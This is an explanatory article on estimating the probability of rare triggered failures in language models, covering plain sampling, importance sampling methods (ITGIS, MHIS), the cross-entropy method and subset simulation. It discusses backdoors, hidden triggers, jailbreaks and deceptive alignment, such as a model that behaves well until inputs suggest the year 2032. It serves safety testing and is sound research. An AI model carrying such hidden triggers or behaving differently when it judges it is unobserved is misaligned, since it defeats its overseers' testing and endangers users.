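# Estimating the probability of rare triggered failures in language models

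## What is being estimated, and why plain sampling misses it

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to do well on typical prompts, then test them on hundreds or thousands more before release. A model can pass these tests and still fail badly on a tiny share of inputs, or fail on an ordinary input once in a very large number of runs. Rare-event estimation aims to estimate how likely such failures are. Its methods predate language models, and engineers use them to estimate how often a well-designed structure fails, while chemists use them to study molecular changes that almost never occur in simulations. Researchers have been adapting them to language models since 2024.

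A *trigger* is a feature of the input, such as a string of characters, a topic or a date, that turns on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. A *backdoor* is a trigger, together with its behaviour, that somebody put into the model on purpose, usually through its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Many triggers are not backdoors, because ordinary training can also create triggers that nobody intended.

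Asking how common a failure is means fixing two more things. The *target event* is a yes-or-no property of the model's output, such as "contains working instructions for a poison". The *input distribution* is the stated rule by which the tester draws prompts. Write M for the model, D for the input distribution and C for a check that returns 1 if an output has the property and 0 if it does not. The quantity of interest is then

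p = Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], where x is a random draw from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem this way for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and call it low probability estimation. C can test for a single word, or it can be a second model acting as a judge. Their example is the event "M writes buggy code", which holds when GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with yes.

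Here is about the simplest case that has the difficulty in it, the *three-token example*. An input consists of ten tokens, each an independent uniform draw from a vocabulary of 1,000. The model behaves well unless the first three tokens are one particular triple, in order, and then it always fails. Each of the three positions matches with probability 1/1,000 and the other seven are irrelevant, so p = (1/1,000)³ = 10⁻⁹, one in a billion. (In absolute terms the failing inputs are anything but scarce. There are 10³⁰ possible inputs, and 10²¹ of them contain the trigger.)

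### Random prompts and random outputs

The formula treats M(x) as a single output. Most deployed models choose each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. "How often does it fail" could therefore mean either of two probabilities. The *prompt-distribution probability* is the chance of the target event when the prompt is drawn at random from D. The *fixed-prompt probability* is the chance of the target event on any one run of a given prompt, where only the sampled output varies.

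Published work is divided between them. Wu and Hilton always take the model's top-scoring token, which makes the output a fixed function of the prompt, so all the randomness comes from D. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) does the same. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt fixed and studies the spread of outputs. Estimates from the two approaches are not comparable, even when both are 10⁻⁶.

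The two are easy to combine. Let r(x) be the fixed-prompt probability at prompt x. If both prompt and output vary, the overall chance of failure is the average of r(x) over D. The randomness in the output can also be treated as part of the input. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a talk (Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*) that a random model is equivalent to a deterministic one that takes some random bits as extra input.

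The difference matters in practice because an average failure probability of 10⁻⁶ can mean that every prompt fails once in a million runs, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Running a single ordinary prompt repeatedly would eventually expose the first problem but never the second. The three-token example is of the second kind, because r(x) is 1 where the trigger is present and 0 everywhere else. A perfect fixed-prompt estimate for an ordinary prompt would be exactly zero, which is correct for that prompt but gives no information about the trigger. The prompt-distribution probability is therefore the one to estimate for hidden triggers. The fixed-prompt probability is useful once somebody has found the trigger, because it measures how reliably the trigger works.

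Output randomness also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its top-scoring token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Harmless rewordings of a request could also change its fixed-prompt probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so even a very good estimate for one wording is weak evidence about similar wordings.

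Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) work with both quantities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure r(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a sample, and then study how its largest values grow as the number of prompts grows. If a deployed model receives n prompts and answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r(x₁))(1 − r(x₂))…(1 − r(xₙ)), and a few prompts with high r(x) often account for most of it.

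### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n prompts from D, run the model on each, and divide the number of failures by n. The literature calls this *plain sampling* method naive or direct Monte Carlo, after a technique that Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis developed for neutron diffusion. The estimate is right on average, and it requires no knowledge of the model's insides. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) shows that its relative error depends only on p and n, not on the dimension of the input, an advantage that more elaborate methods can lack. For a given p and n, longer prompts increase the compute per run but not the relative error.

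Plain sampling needs more samples to reach a given relative error as the failure probability p shrinks. The fraction of failures in n samples has variance p(1 − p)/n, so its relative error, the standard deviation divided by p, is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) for small p. Since np is the expected number of failures, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up, and a 10% error takes about 100 of them. In general, a relative error of δ requires n = 1/(pδ²) samples, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives, which is 100 million for a one-in-a-million event at 10% error.

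| True probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (the three-token example) | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Plain sampling needs a very large number of outputs even when a rough estimate is enough. Yang and colleagues required only that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters and is very small by current standards, and estimated the probabilities of ten tokens appearing in a 50-token output from a fixed prompt. Each probability was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling needed about 92 million outputs per estimate, which took about 2.1 million seconds, or more than three weeks, on a graphics processor. At those probabilities, 92 million outputs would contain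 about three failures on average, so nearly all of the sampling is needed just to see the event at all.

With any smaller budget, the most likely result is no failures, and people often misread that result. The probability that n samples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So n samples without a failure support a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, and no tighter. A million runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that p is below three in a million. In the three-token example, a million runs produce no failures 99.9% of the time, and the bound they support is 3,000 times the true value. That bound is valid, but reporting the count of zero as an estimate of p would be an error.

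Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that for a sufficiently improbable event, the plain-sampling estimate is almost certain to be zero. Wu and Hilton add that such an estimate cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters because a large enough deployment would run into a 10⁻¹⁰ failure within days, but in practice would never run into a 10⁻²⁰ one.

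### Why such small numbers matter

Volume of use is the most straightforward reason. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show that a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur there thousands of times daily. A one-in-a-billion behaviour would occur two or three times a day. By the 3/n rule, a developer relying only on clean test runs would need 7.5 billion of them to show with 95% confidence that a single target event will occur less than once a day on average. That is equivalent to three days of the service's entire traffic.

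Jones and colleagues stress that scale is enough by itself to produce this gap. Even if test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, there are so many more of the real ones that failures will appear in deployment that testing never showed. (It pays to be careful with the arithmetic here. A million prompts with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ each produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. Angell and colleagues run the two together in a footnote; they agree only when the expected number is well below one.)

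The prompts a model receives can also change, and Parulekar and Liu remark that the rarity of a failure is often relative. In the three-token example, if the triple becomes the name of a popular product, the failure stops being rare even though the model hasn't changed. Hilton gives a more worrying example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year, behaves exactly as its developers want if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different from then on. Its failure probability is close to zero on documents written today and close to one on documents from 2032. This is a case of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it classifies its situation as training or testing.

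Deliberate attack is the extreme form of such a change. An attacker who knows the triple can type it in and cause the failure with probability 1, while one who can only draw from D needs about 1/p attempts, here a billion. Real attackers fall between the two because they have hints, gradients and each other's published prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the theoretical proposal behind Wu and Hilton's work, points out that users may put more resources into searching for a bad input than the developer put into training against one, and that people often find such prompts, known as jailbreaks, shortly after a model's release. A small p is therefore much less reassuring about deliberate attacks than about accidental failures.

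### The number belongs to the model and the distribution together

None of these changes alters p, which depends on both M and D. "The model's failure probability" is meaningless unless the distribution is named. The useful question is how far a number measured under D constrains what happens under other distributions.

There is a simple bound. Suppose that no input is more than K times likelier in deployment than it is under D. The deployment failure probability is the sum, over all failing inputs, of each input's probability in deployment. Every term in that sum is at most K times the corresponding term under D, so the total is at most K times p. In the three-token example, say that real users only ever begin with one of 100 of the 1,000 tokens, with everything else still uniform. Then K is 10, and the deployment probability is at most 10⁻⁸. It is exactly 10⁻⁸ if the trigger's first token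 is among the hundred, and zero otherwise. (The bound multiplies the true p. If all one has is an estimate, any error in it gets carried along, and an estimate that is 50 times too low gives a bound that is 50 times too low.)

K can be very large because it compares the probabilities of whole prompts, and small differences per token compound. If each token of a prompt is 1% more likely in deployment than under D, a prompt of 1,000 such tokens is about 21,000 times more likely. Only the ratio on the failing inputs matters, but nobody knows in advance which inputs those are. If D leaves out some inputs that occur in deployment, there is no finite K. If the trigger is among those inputs, the true failure probability under D is zero, and even a perfect estimator would report zero for a model that fails in deployment. Better sampling can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of D.

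D could be the real stream of deployment prompts. A developer can sample past traffic, which deals with part of the shift, but can't sample next year's. A subtler problem is that the tester may not know how the properties of real prompts are correlated. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critical LessWrong essay by a former Alignment Research Center researcher, gives the example of a model that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, they coincide with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how people write, so even close study of the model may not settle it. This argument seems right, and it applies to any method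 that calculates the probability of a conjunction from its parts. With an artificial D, the tester chooses the correlations and so knows them.

### A distribution wide enough to contain the trigger

To deal with the missing trigger, the Alignment Research Center proposes giving up on realism and making D very wide. Wu and Hilton suggest that, to detect deceptive alignment, one could craft an input distribution that gives some probability, however small, to every input that might occur in deployment, and then estimate the probability of catastrophe under that distribution. The tester then needs only a rule for generating newspaper articles that would very occasionally produce one that convinces the model it is 2032, and doesn't have to produce that article directly.

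There are several ideas for building such a rule. The Alignment Research Center proposes adding noise to the training distribution. In the limit this becomes the uniform distribution, which is guaranteed to contain any catastrophic input that exists but is mostly gibberish. It also proposes treating a red team (a group that hunts for inputs that make a model misbehave) as a distribution, and estimating how likely the team's process was to find such an input rather than just checking whether it found one. For the 2032 case, Hilton suggests randomising whatever the tester can't get right. A forged article from the future has to name a president, and a wrong name may reveal the forgery, so the tester draws the name at random and does the same for other details until some small part of the distribution looks convincing.

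K is now enormous, so a number from a distribution like this can't be used as a forecast. For example, if D is uniform over the ten-token inputs and deployment always uses the same one, K is 10³⁰ and the bound is useless. The number might still distinguish a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some condition from one that would not do so under any. A crude estimate would be enough for that, provided the harmless model scores far lower.

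Wu and Hilton require the definition of catastrophe to be so demanding that the model could not meet it "by accident". This condition matters because most inputs from a wide D are nonsense, and models do odd things with nonsense. If the target event were the output of one rude word, a harmless model might produce it on one nonsense prompt in a billion, and that accidental rate would hide a real trigger with probability 10⁻¹². The Alignment Research Center argues that truly catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident, so the accidental rate should be negligible compared with even a very rare deliberate one. That is plausible for an event like "designs and conceals a working weapon", but much less plausible for the single-token events that researchers can measure today.

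The condition also applies to the judge, and the Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build one that meets it. A judge weaker than the model may miss a catastrophe that the model has disguised. It may also raise false alarms on strange outputs, as image classifiers do when they mislabel pictures that someone has subtly altered. If false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's failures, the two kinds of model become indistinguishable again.

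Widening D also makes p smaller. If the vocabulary in the three-token example grows from 1,000 tokens to 50,000, p falls from 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and plain sampling needs 125,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy. Some triggers are too rare for sampling to find under any D a tester could build. The LessWrong essay gives an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester who doesn't have them can only guess. A D made of random guesses technically contains the trigger, but a guess at a factor some 300 digits long has a chance below 10⁻³⁰⁰ of being right. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its method doesn't yet handle such cases, and hopes to cover them by building into the estimate any information the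 model has about its future inputs. The essay, written after a year of work on the agenda, reports no known proposal for doing that.

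## Importance sampling over prompts

With plain sampling, almost every run uses a prompt that doesn't cause a failure. Importance sampling instead draws prompts from a different distribution, called the *proposal*, under which failures are common. It corrects for the change by weighting each failure by the prompt's probability under D divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal makes a prompt a million times likelier than D does, a failure on that prompt counts as a millionth of a failure.

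Write D(x) for the probability of prompt x under the input distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The *importance weight* of a prompt is w(x) = D(x)/Q(x). The tester draws n prompts from Q, runs the model on each, and computes

p̂ = [ w(x₁)f(x₁) + w(x₂)f(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ) ] / n.

This estimate is right on average. The expected value of a single term is the sum, over every prompt that Q can produce, of Q(x) × D(x)/Q(x) × f(x). The Q(x)s cancel, which leaves the sum of D(x)f(x), and that is the total probability of the failing prompts under D, or p. The argument works for any Q, good or bad, provided Q gives some probability to every failing prompt that D can produce. If Q leaves a failing prompt out, its D(x) never enters the sum, and the estimate is too low on average by exactly D(x). (Leaving out harmless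 prompts costs nothing, since they contribute zero anyway.)

An estimator that is right on average can still be unreliable if its estimates vary widely. For example, one that returns zero 999,999 times out of a million and a million times p the other time is right on average, but almost all of its estimates are zero. In importance sampling, the spread of the estimates depends on the choice of Q. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy, but that it can also give infinite variance. The variance is finite if the set of prompts is finite and Q gives every prompt a nonzero probability, but it can easily be higher than with plain sampling.

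### The ideal proposal, and the two ways to fall short of it

There is a proposal with no spread at all. It draws only failing prompts, in the same proportions as D would:

Q*(x) = D(x)f(x)/p.

Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. However, the formula for the ideal proposal contains p, the quantity being estimated. Yang and colleagues point this out for their own version of the problem, and Angell and colleagues add that sampling from the ideal proposal is generally intractable. Drawing prompts from D and discarding the harmless ones would work, but this is plain sampling and takes 1/p draws on average for each prompt kept. In the three-token example, the ideal proposal fixes the first three tokens to the triple and draws the other seven uniformly, which is easy only if one already knows the triple.

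A real proposal can fall short of this ideal by producing too few failures, or by producing them in the wrong proportions. Yang and colleagues split the variance accordingly. Let h be the share of the proposal's draws that fail. Let v be the variance of the weights among those failing draws, divided by the square of their mean. Then the squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/n) × [ (1 − h)/h + v/h ].

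The first term is large when failures are still rare under the proposal, and the second is large when the failures have uneven weights. If Q equals D, every weight is 1, so v is zero, h equals p, and the formula reduces to the one for plain sampling.

Suppose a tester in the three-token example has a good hunch about the trigger. The tester's proposal gives the right token probability 0.5 in each of the first three positions, shares the other 0.5 equally among the remaining 999 tokens, and leaves the last seven positions unchanged. It produces the full triple 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, and each failure has weight (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. A thousand samples contain about 125 failures, which gives an estimate of 125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹, the true probability. All the failures have the same weight, so v is zero and the squared relative error is 7/1,000, or a relative error of about 8%. Plain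 sampling would need about 1.4 × 10¹¹ samples to reach the same error.

### How uneven weights ruin an estimate

If the model also has a second trigger, another triple that shares no token with the first in any position, the true probability of failure is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Under the same proposal, the second triple has a probability of about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, lower than under D, because the tester took probability away from every token except the three favoured ones. A thousand samples will almost certainly contain about 125 failures from the first trigger and none from the second, so the estimate will be near 10⁻⁹, half the true value.

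The estimate is still right on average, but only because very rare, huge overestimates offset the usual underestimates. A failure from the second trigger has a weight of about 8, so a single one among the thousand samples would raise the estimate to about 0.008, four million times the true value. By the variance formula, this proposal has about four times the variance of plain sampling, even though one draw in eight is a failure.

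The tester would see no sign of the problem in the sample. The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. The standard formula is (Σw)²/Σw². Here it gives 125 for the 125 observed failures, the highest possible value, because all the observed weights are identical. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, observed weights can't show whether the sampling covers failures that never appeared. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, though a low one is still a reason to distrust it.

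Theorems about the required sample size disagree over cases like this. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is about exp(KL). Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(Q*(x)/Q(x)) over the failing prompts, weighted by their probability under D. The rule works well with one trigger. It gives 10⁹ samples for plain sampling and 8 for the tester's proposal, which is about how many each takes to see a first failure. With two triggers it gives roughly 126,000 samples for the tester's proposal, but that many draws have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of including the second trigger.

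The sharp threshold on sample size relies on the logarithms of the weights clustering around their average, but with two triggers they form two clumps, far apart. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that averaging logarithms dampens the rare, very large weights, whereas the older rule averages squared weights and lets them dominate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives a guarantee based on the older rule, which requires a sample size well above the average squared weight when the weights are scaled to average one. The average squared weight is 8 for one trigger and about two billion for two. The more pessimistic figure seems right for safety testing, because testers worry mostly about failures that nobody has seen.

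A standard safeguard, which Hesterberg (1995) suggests in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, is to include the original distribution D in the proposal, so that a fraction λ of the draws comes from D. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the result is never much worse than plain sampling with λn samples. A tester who sets λ to 0.1 risks, at worst, needing about ten times as many runs as plain sampling would. The safeguard does very little to find the second trigger, however, because plain sampling wouldn't have found it either.

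Positions that have nothing to do with the failure can also make the weights uneven. When the tokens are independent, a prompt's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small errors multiply. Suppose the tester's proposal is right about the trigger, but noise makes half of the vocabulary 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely in each of the seven irrelevant positions. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy rises more than eightfold. With 100 irrelevant positions, the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 3 × 10¹², and the proposal is useless. An automatic method for building proposals therefore has to identify these positions and leave D unchanged there.

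### Tilting each token separately

So far we have assumed that the tester already has a decent proposal. Wu and Hilton devised two automatic ways of constructing one for a language model. They consider the event that the model's top-scoring next token is some chosen token t, on prompts whose tokens are drawn independently, each from a known set of probabilities for its position. The model computes a raw number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the largest logit is the top-scoring one. The logit of t varies even among prompts where another token scores higher, so it can serve as a *score*, a number that is available before the failure occurs and indicates how close a prompt is to it.

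*Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) presents estimating the probability of rare failures as an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers find an input that makes the model misbehave and then train on it. The search techniques still overlap considerably, since both of Wu and Hilton's methods follow gradients towards bad prompts.

The simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. It keeps the tokens independent and changes the probabilities position by position:

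1. Start with the proposal equal to D, and draw a batch of prompts from it.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of t's logit with respect to the input tokens. This gives one number for every position and every vocabulary token, which approximates how much the logit would change if that token replaced the current one.
3. Average these numbers over prompts to get a value sᵢ(a) for each token a in each position i.
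4. Set the new proposal for position i to be proportional to Dᵢ(a) × exp(sᵢ(a)/T), where T is a temperature that controls how strongly the gradients count.
5. Repeat, because the averages depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the averages. Then draw prompts from the result, and weight each failure by the product of Dᵢ/Qᵢ over its positions.

Multiplying a probability by the exponential of a score is called exponential tilting, a standard technique for rare events. The choice of temperature T involves the same trade-off as the variance formula. A low T makes failures more common, but every error in the averaged gradients then makes the weights more uneven. A high T leaves the proposal close to D.

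The hand-made proposal in the three-token example is what ITGIS would arrive at under favourable conditions. A trigger token goes from probability 0.001 to 0.5 if its average gradient exceeds the other tokens' by T × ln 999, or about 6.9T. So if each of the three tokens separately pushes the bad output's logit up by that much, and the other positions have no effect, the method recovers the proposal without anybody knowing the triple in advance. (If the logit moves only when all three tokens are present, the averaged gradients contain next to no information about them. That is a different and much harder situation.)

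ITGIS works poorly when the failure depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose two ten-token phrases each cause the failure, the phrases differ in every position, and mixtures of them do nothing. An independent proposal that gives both phrases equal weight samples each position separately. Even if it puts no probability on any other token, only 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations are complete phrases, so on average one draw in 512 causes the failure. Concentrating the proposal on one phrase would avoid this, but it would then miss the other, with the consequences already described.

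### A random walk over whole prompts

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling or MHIS, drops the independence of the tokens. It tilts whole prompts by the logit that the model actually computes for them:

Q(x) is proportional to D(x) × exp(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the logit of t on prompt x.

This proposal would give high probability to both phrases in the example above and very little to the mixtures. It is hard to sample from directly, because making its probabilities sum to one would require running the model on every possible prompt. MHIS therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk whose steps the algorithm accepts or rejects so that, in the long run, the walk visits each prompt in proportion to its probability under Q.

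The walk starts from a prompt drawn from D. At each step the algorithm picks a random position and computes the gradient there. It then draws a replacement token, favouring tokens that should raise the logit according to the gradient. Wu and Hilton adapted this swap from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding jailbreaks. Next the algorithm runs the model on the changed prompt x′ and accepts the change with probability

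min( 1, [ Q(x′) g(x | x′) ] / [ Q(x) g(x′ | x) ] ),

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of suggesting x′ from x. If it rejects the change, the walk stays put for that step. The unknown constant in Q cancels from the ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it. The g terms undo the bias that the gradient introduces, which means that poor gradients slow the walk down but don't change the distribution it settles into. That is a real advantage over ITGIS, where the averaged gradients are the proposal.

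Successive prompts in the walk differ in at most one token, so a thousand steps provide much less information than a thousand independent draws. A finite walk may also never get from one ten-token phrase to the other, because that requires ten swaps through prompts that score badly.

The missing constant also affects the weights, because the walk samples prompts from Q without computing Q(x). The weights are therefore known only up to a common factor, as exp(−L(x)/T). A standard remedy is to divide the total weight of the failing prompts by the total weight of all the prompts visited. But most of the weight in the denominator should come from ordinary prompts with low logits, which the walk rarely visits. A temperature low enough to make failures common can therefore leave the denominator badly estimated.

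### What the benchmark measured

Wu and Hilton tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and Python tokens ending in a colon. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) to get reference probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Running this many prompts is practical only because the models are so small.

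Each estimation method could then make 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would find on average 0.66 failures at the top of the probability range and 0.00007 at the bottom.

They scored the estimates with a loss that is zero for a perfect estimate and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate that is a little under four times too low, or about eleven times too high, has a loss of 1.48. The baseline is the best single estimate to use for every token.

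| Method | Average loss, 1-layer model | Average loss, 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Both methods clearly beat the constant. They also did better than QLD and GLD, which extrapolate from the model's internal values without looking for a failing prompt. ITGIS is better than MHIS on the one-layer model but worse on the four-layer model, because its loss rises by 0.55 between the two while MHIS's falls slightly.

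Wu and Hilton attribute the trend to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions of their input and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. ITGIS assumes both linearity and independence, so it should lose accuracy first. This explanation seems plausible and fits how the two methods work. But the trend comes from three very small models, and the constant's loss also differed between models, so the sets of target tokens were not equally hard.

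The absolute accuracy is modest, even though these losses were measured after applying a correction curve. The curve was fitted for each method using tokens whose true probabilities were known, and a tester estimating the probability of a single unknown failure would have no such data. The reference values are also unreliable for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in 2³² samples, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%. Yang and colleagues criticize the benchmark for this, describing its reference hits as sparse and high in variance.

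The first of two restrictions on the results is that Wu and Hilton measured only inputs with independent tokens, whereas the tokens in real prompts depend heavily on one another. ITGIS requires independence by construction. MHIS doesn't strictly need it, since its acceptance rule only requires the ratio D(x′)/D(x), which a tester can calculate for any distribution with known probabilities, including prompts that another language model writes.

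The restriction to a single output token looks more serious, because the methods search for prompts that raise that token's logit, and most failures that people worry about have no such number. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent issuing a combination of tool calls that deletes important data. It is clear whether the deletion happened, but there may be no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to it. The benchmark's targets are also all rare outputs of ordinarily trained models, so the losses don't show how either method would perform on a deliberately hidden trigger.

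### A faster walk, and a larger model

MHIS wastes compute by running the model on swaps that it then rejects. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues add a gradient-based test that takes little compute and discards unpromising swaps before the model evaluates them. They compared this delayed-acceptance version with the original on 350 reference probabilities. It cut runtime by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy, and was also faster on the two- and four-layer models.

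Cao and colleagues then tried GPT-2, where the estimates from both versions differed significantly from the true probabilities. They suspect that the estimates were too low because, for probabilities around 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 2¹⁶ calls, the walk rarely reached the failing prompts and the effective sample sizes were tiny. They offer this as speculation, but one would expect it of a walk that changes one token at a time in a larger space. If they're right, a 16% saving won't fix the estimates, because the walk needs a better way to reach the failing prompts. The result is also evidence against reading the four-layer losses as a sign that MHIS improves with scale.

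### Learning the proposal from observed failures

Both of Wu and Hilton's methods need gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoid gradients by learning the proposal from failures they have already found. They study mundane unreliability ("five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time). They turned school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 possible fillings, and D is uniform over them. The target event is a wrong answer after a majority vote among K sampled solutions, so the probability averages over both the prompt and the output.

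They use the cross-entropy method, which dates from the 1990s. The proposal gives each blank its own probabilities, independent of the other blanks, much as ITGIS does for token positions. In each round, they draw a batch of problems from the current proposal and keep only those the model gets wrong. For each blank, they compute how often each value occurs among these failures, using importance weights so that the frequencies reflect D. They then move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, they mix D into the proposal, using Hesterberg's device with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and compute the weighted estimate.

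Treating the blanks as independent is good enough here because the failures were surprisingly concentrated. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, running with low reasoning effort, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one area was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Such a value is close to being a trigger, though nobody planted it and the resulting error is an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

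For Gemini on that second template, the number of problems needed for a given precision fell 156-fold, the best result. This was an outlier, as the next largest gain was about 17-fold and the median across the 52 settings tested at λ = 0.1 was a little under threefold. Gains were largest where failures were rare and concentrated. They usually grew with the number of votes, because voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that depend on the problem. On the Gemini template, the gain was 1.06-fold with 4 votes, 2.75-fold with 8, and 156-fold with 16. Where errors were spread widely over the fillings, there was little to learn, and a few settings did no better than plain sampling.

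These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Kim and colleagues reported the best trade-off across many batch sizes, and counted only settings whose confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. A tester who didn't know the true value could not select settings this way. Kim and colleagues also saved compute by resampling from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per problem instead of generating new ones.

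The method distinguished models that ordinary benchmarks would treat as equally good. On one template with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as often. But both rates are above one in ten thousand, which means three nines of reliability rather than five, and plain sampling could measure them on a moderate budget.

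The update rule makes much lower probabilities hard to estimate. When a batch contains no failures, the algorithm leaves the proposal unchanged, so it makes no progress until plain sampling finds the first failure. The largest configuration draws a million problems during learning. In the three-token example, these would almost certainly all miss the triple, and the learned proposal would still be D. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate reliably. For those with no failures in a million draws, they gave an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, the same bound plain sampling would have given.

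## Subset simulation and splitting over prompts

The cross-entropy method gets no information from a batch of prompts that contains no failures. But if the tester has a score for how close each prompt came to failing, even that batch is informative. Subset simulation starts from the prompts that came closest, searches around them for prompts that come closer still, and tracks how improbable each step was.

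### A small probability as a product of larger ones

A fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row about once in a billion attempts, so someone tossing it in sets of 30 will almost never see it happen. But the probability is a product of 30 factors, each the chance of another head given that every earlier toss was a head. Each factor is one half, and a few hundred tosses are enough to measure any one of them. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* introduces subset simulation with a similar coin example.

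For prompts, the score takes the place of the number of heads. Let S(x) be the score of prompt x, and choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, all low enough that every failing prompt scores at least Lₖ. Then

p = Pr[S(x) ≥ L₁] × Pr[S(x) ≥ L₂ | S(x) ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[x fails | S(x) ≥ Lₖ].

This equation is exact. The difficulty is choosing levels that keep every factor reasonably large, and drawing prompts from above each level when it is so high that D rarely produces them.

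Several fields arrived at the same idea. The OpenTURNS statistics library's documentation page, *Subset sampling method*, traces it to Kahn and Harris, who used it in 1951 to study neutrons and called it *splitting*. Whenever a simulated particle got deeper into a shield, they replaced it with several copies so that some would get through. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) developed the version that engineers use, originally for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. Cérou, Guyader and others developed *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which also chooses its levels as it runs. The differences between these versions matter little here. Researchers have also applied the idea to a model's internal activations and to partly written outputs.

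With N prompts per level and a tenth kept each time, the algorithm is as follows:

1. Draw N prompts from D, run the model on each, and compute the scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the best tenth of the prompts reach. The estimated chance of reaching it is then 0.1 by construction.
3. Keep that tenth as *seeds* and discard the rest.
4. From each seed, take nine steps of an MCMC walk that can't drop below the level. Seeds and steps together make up a new population of N.
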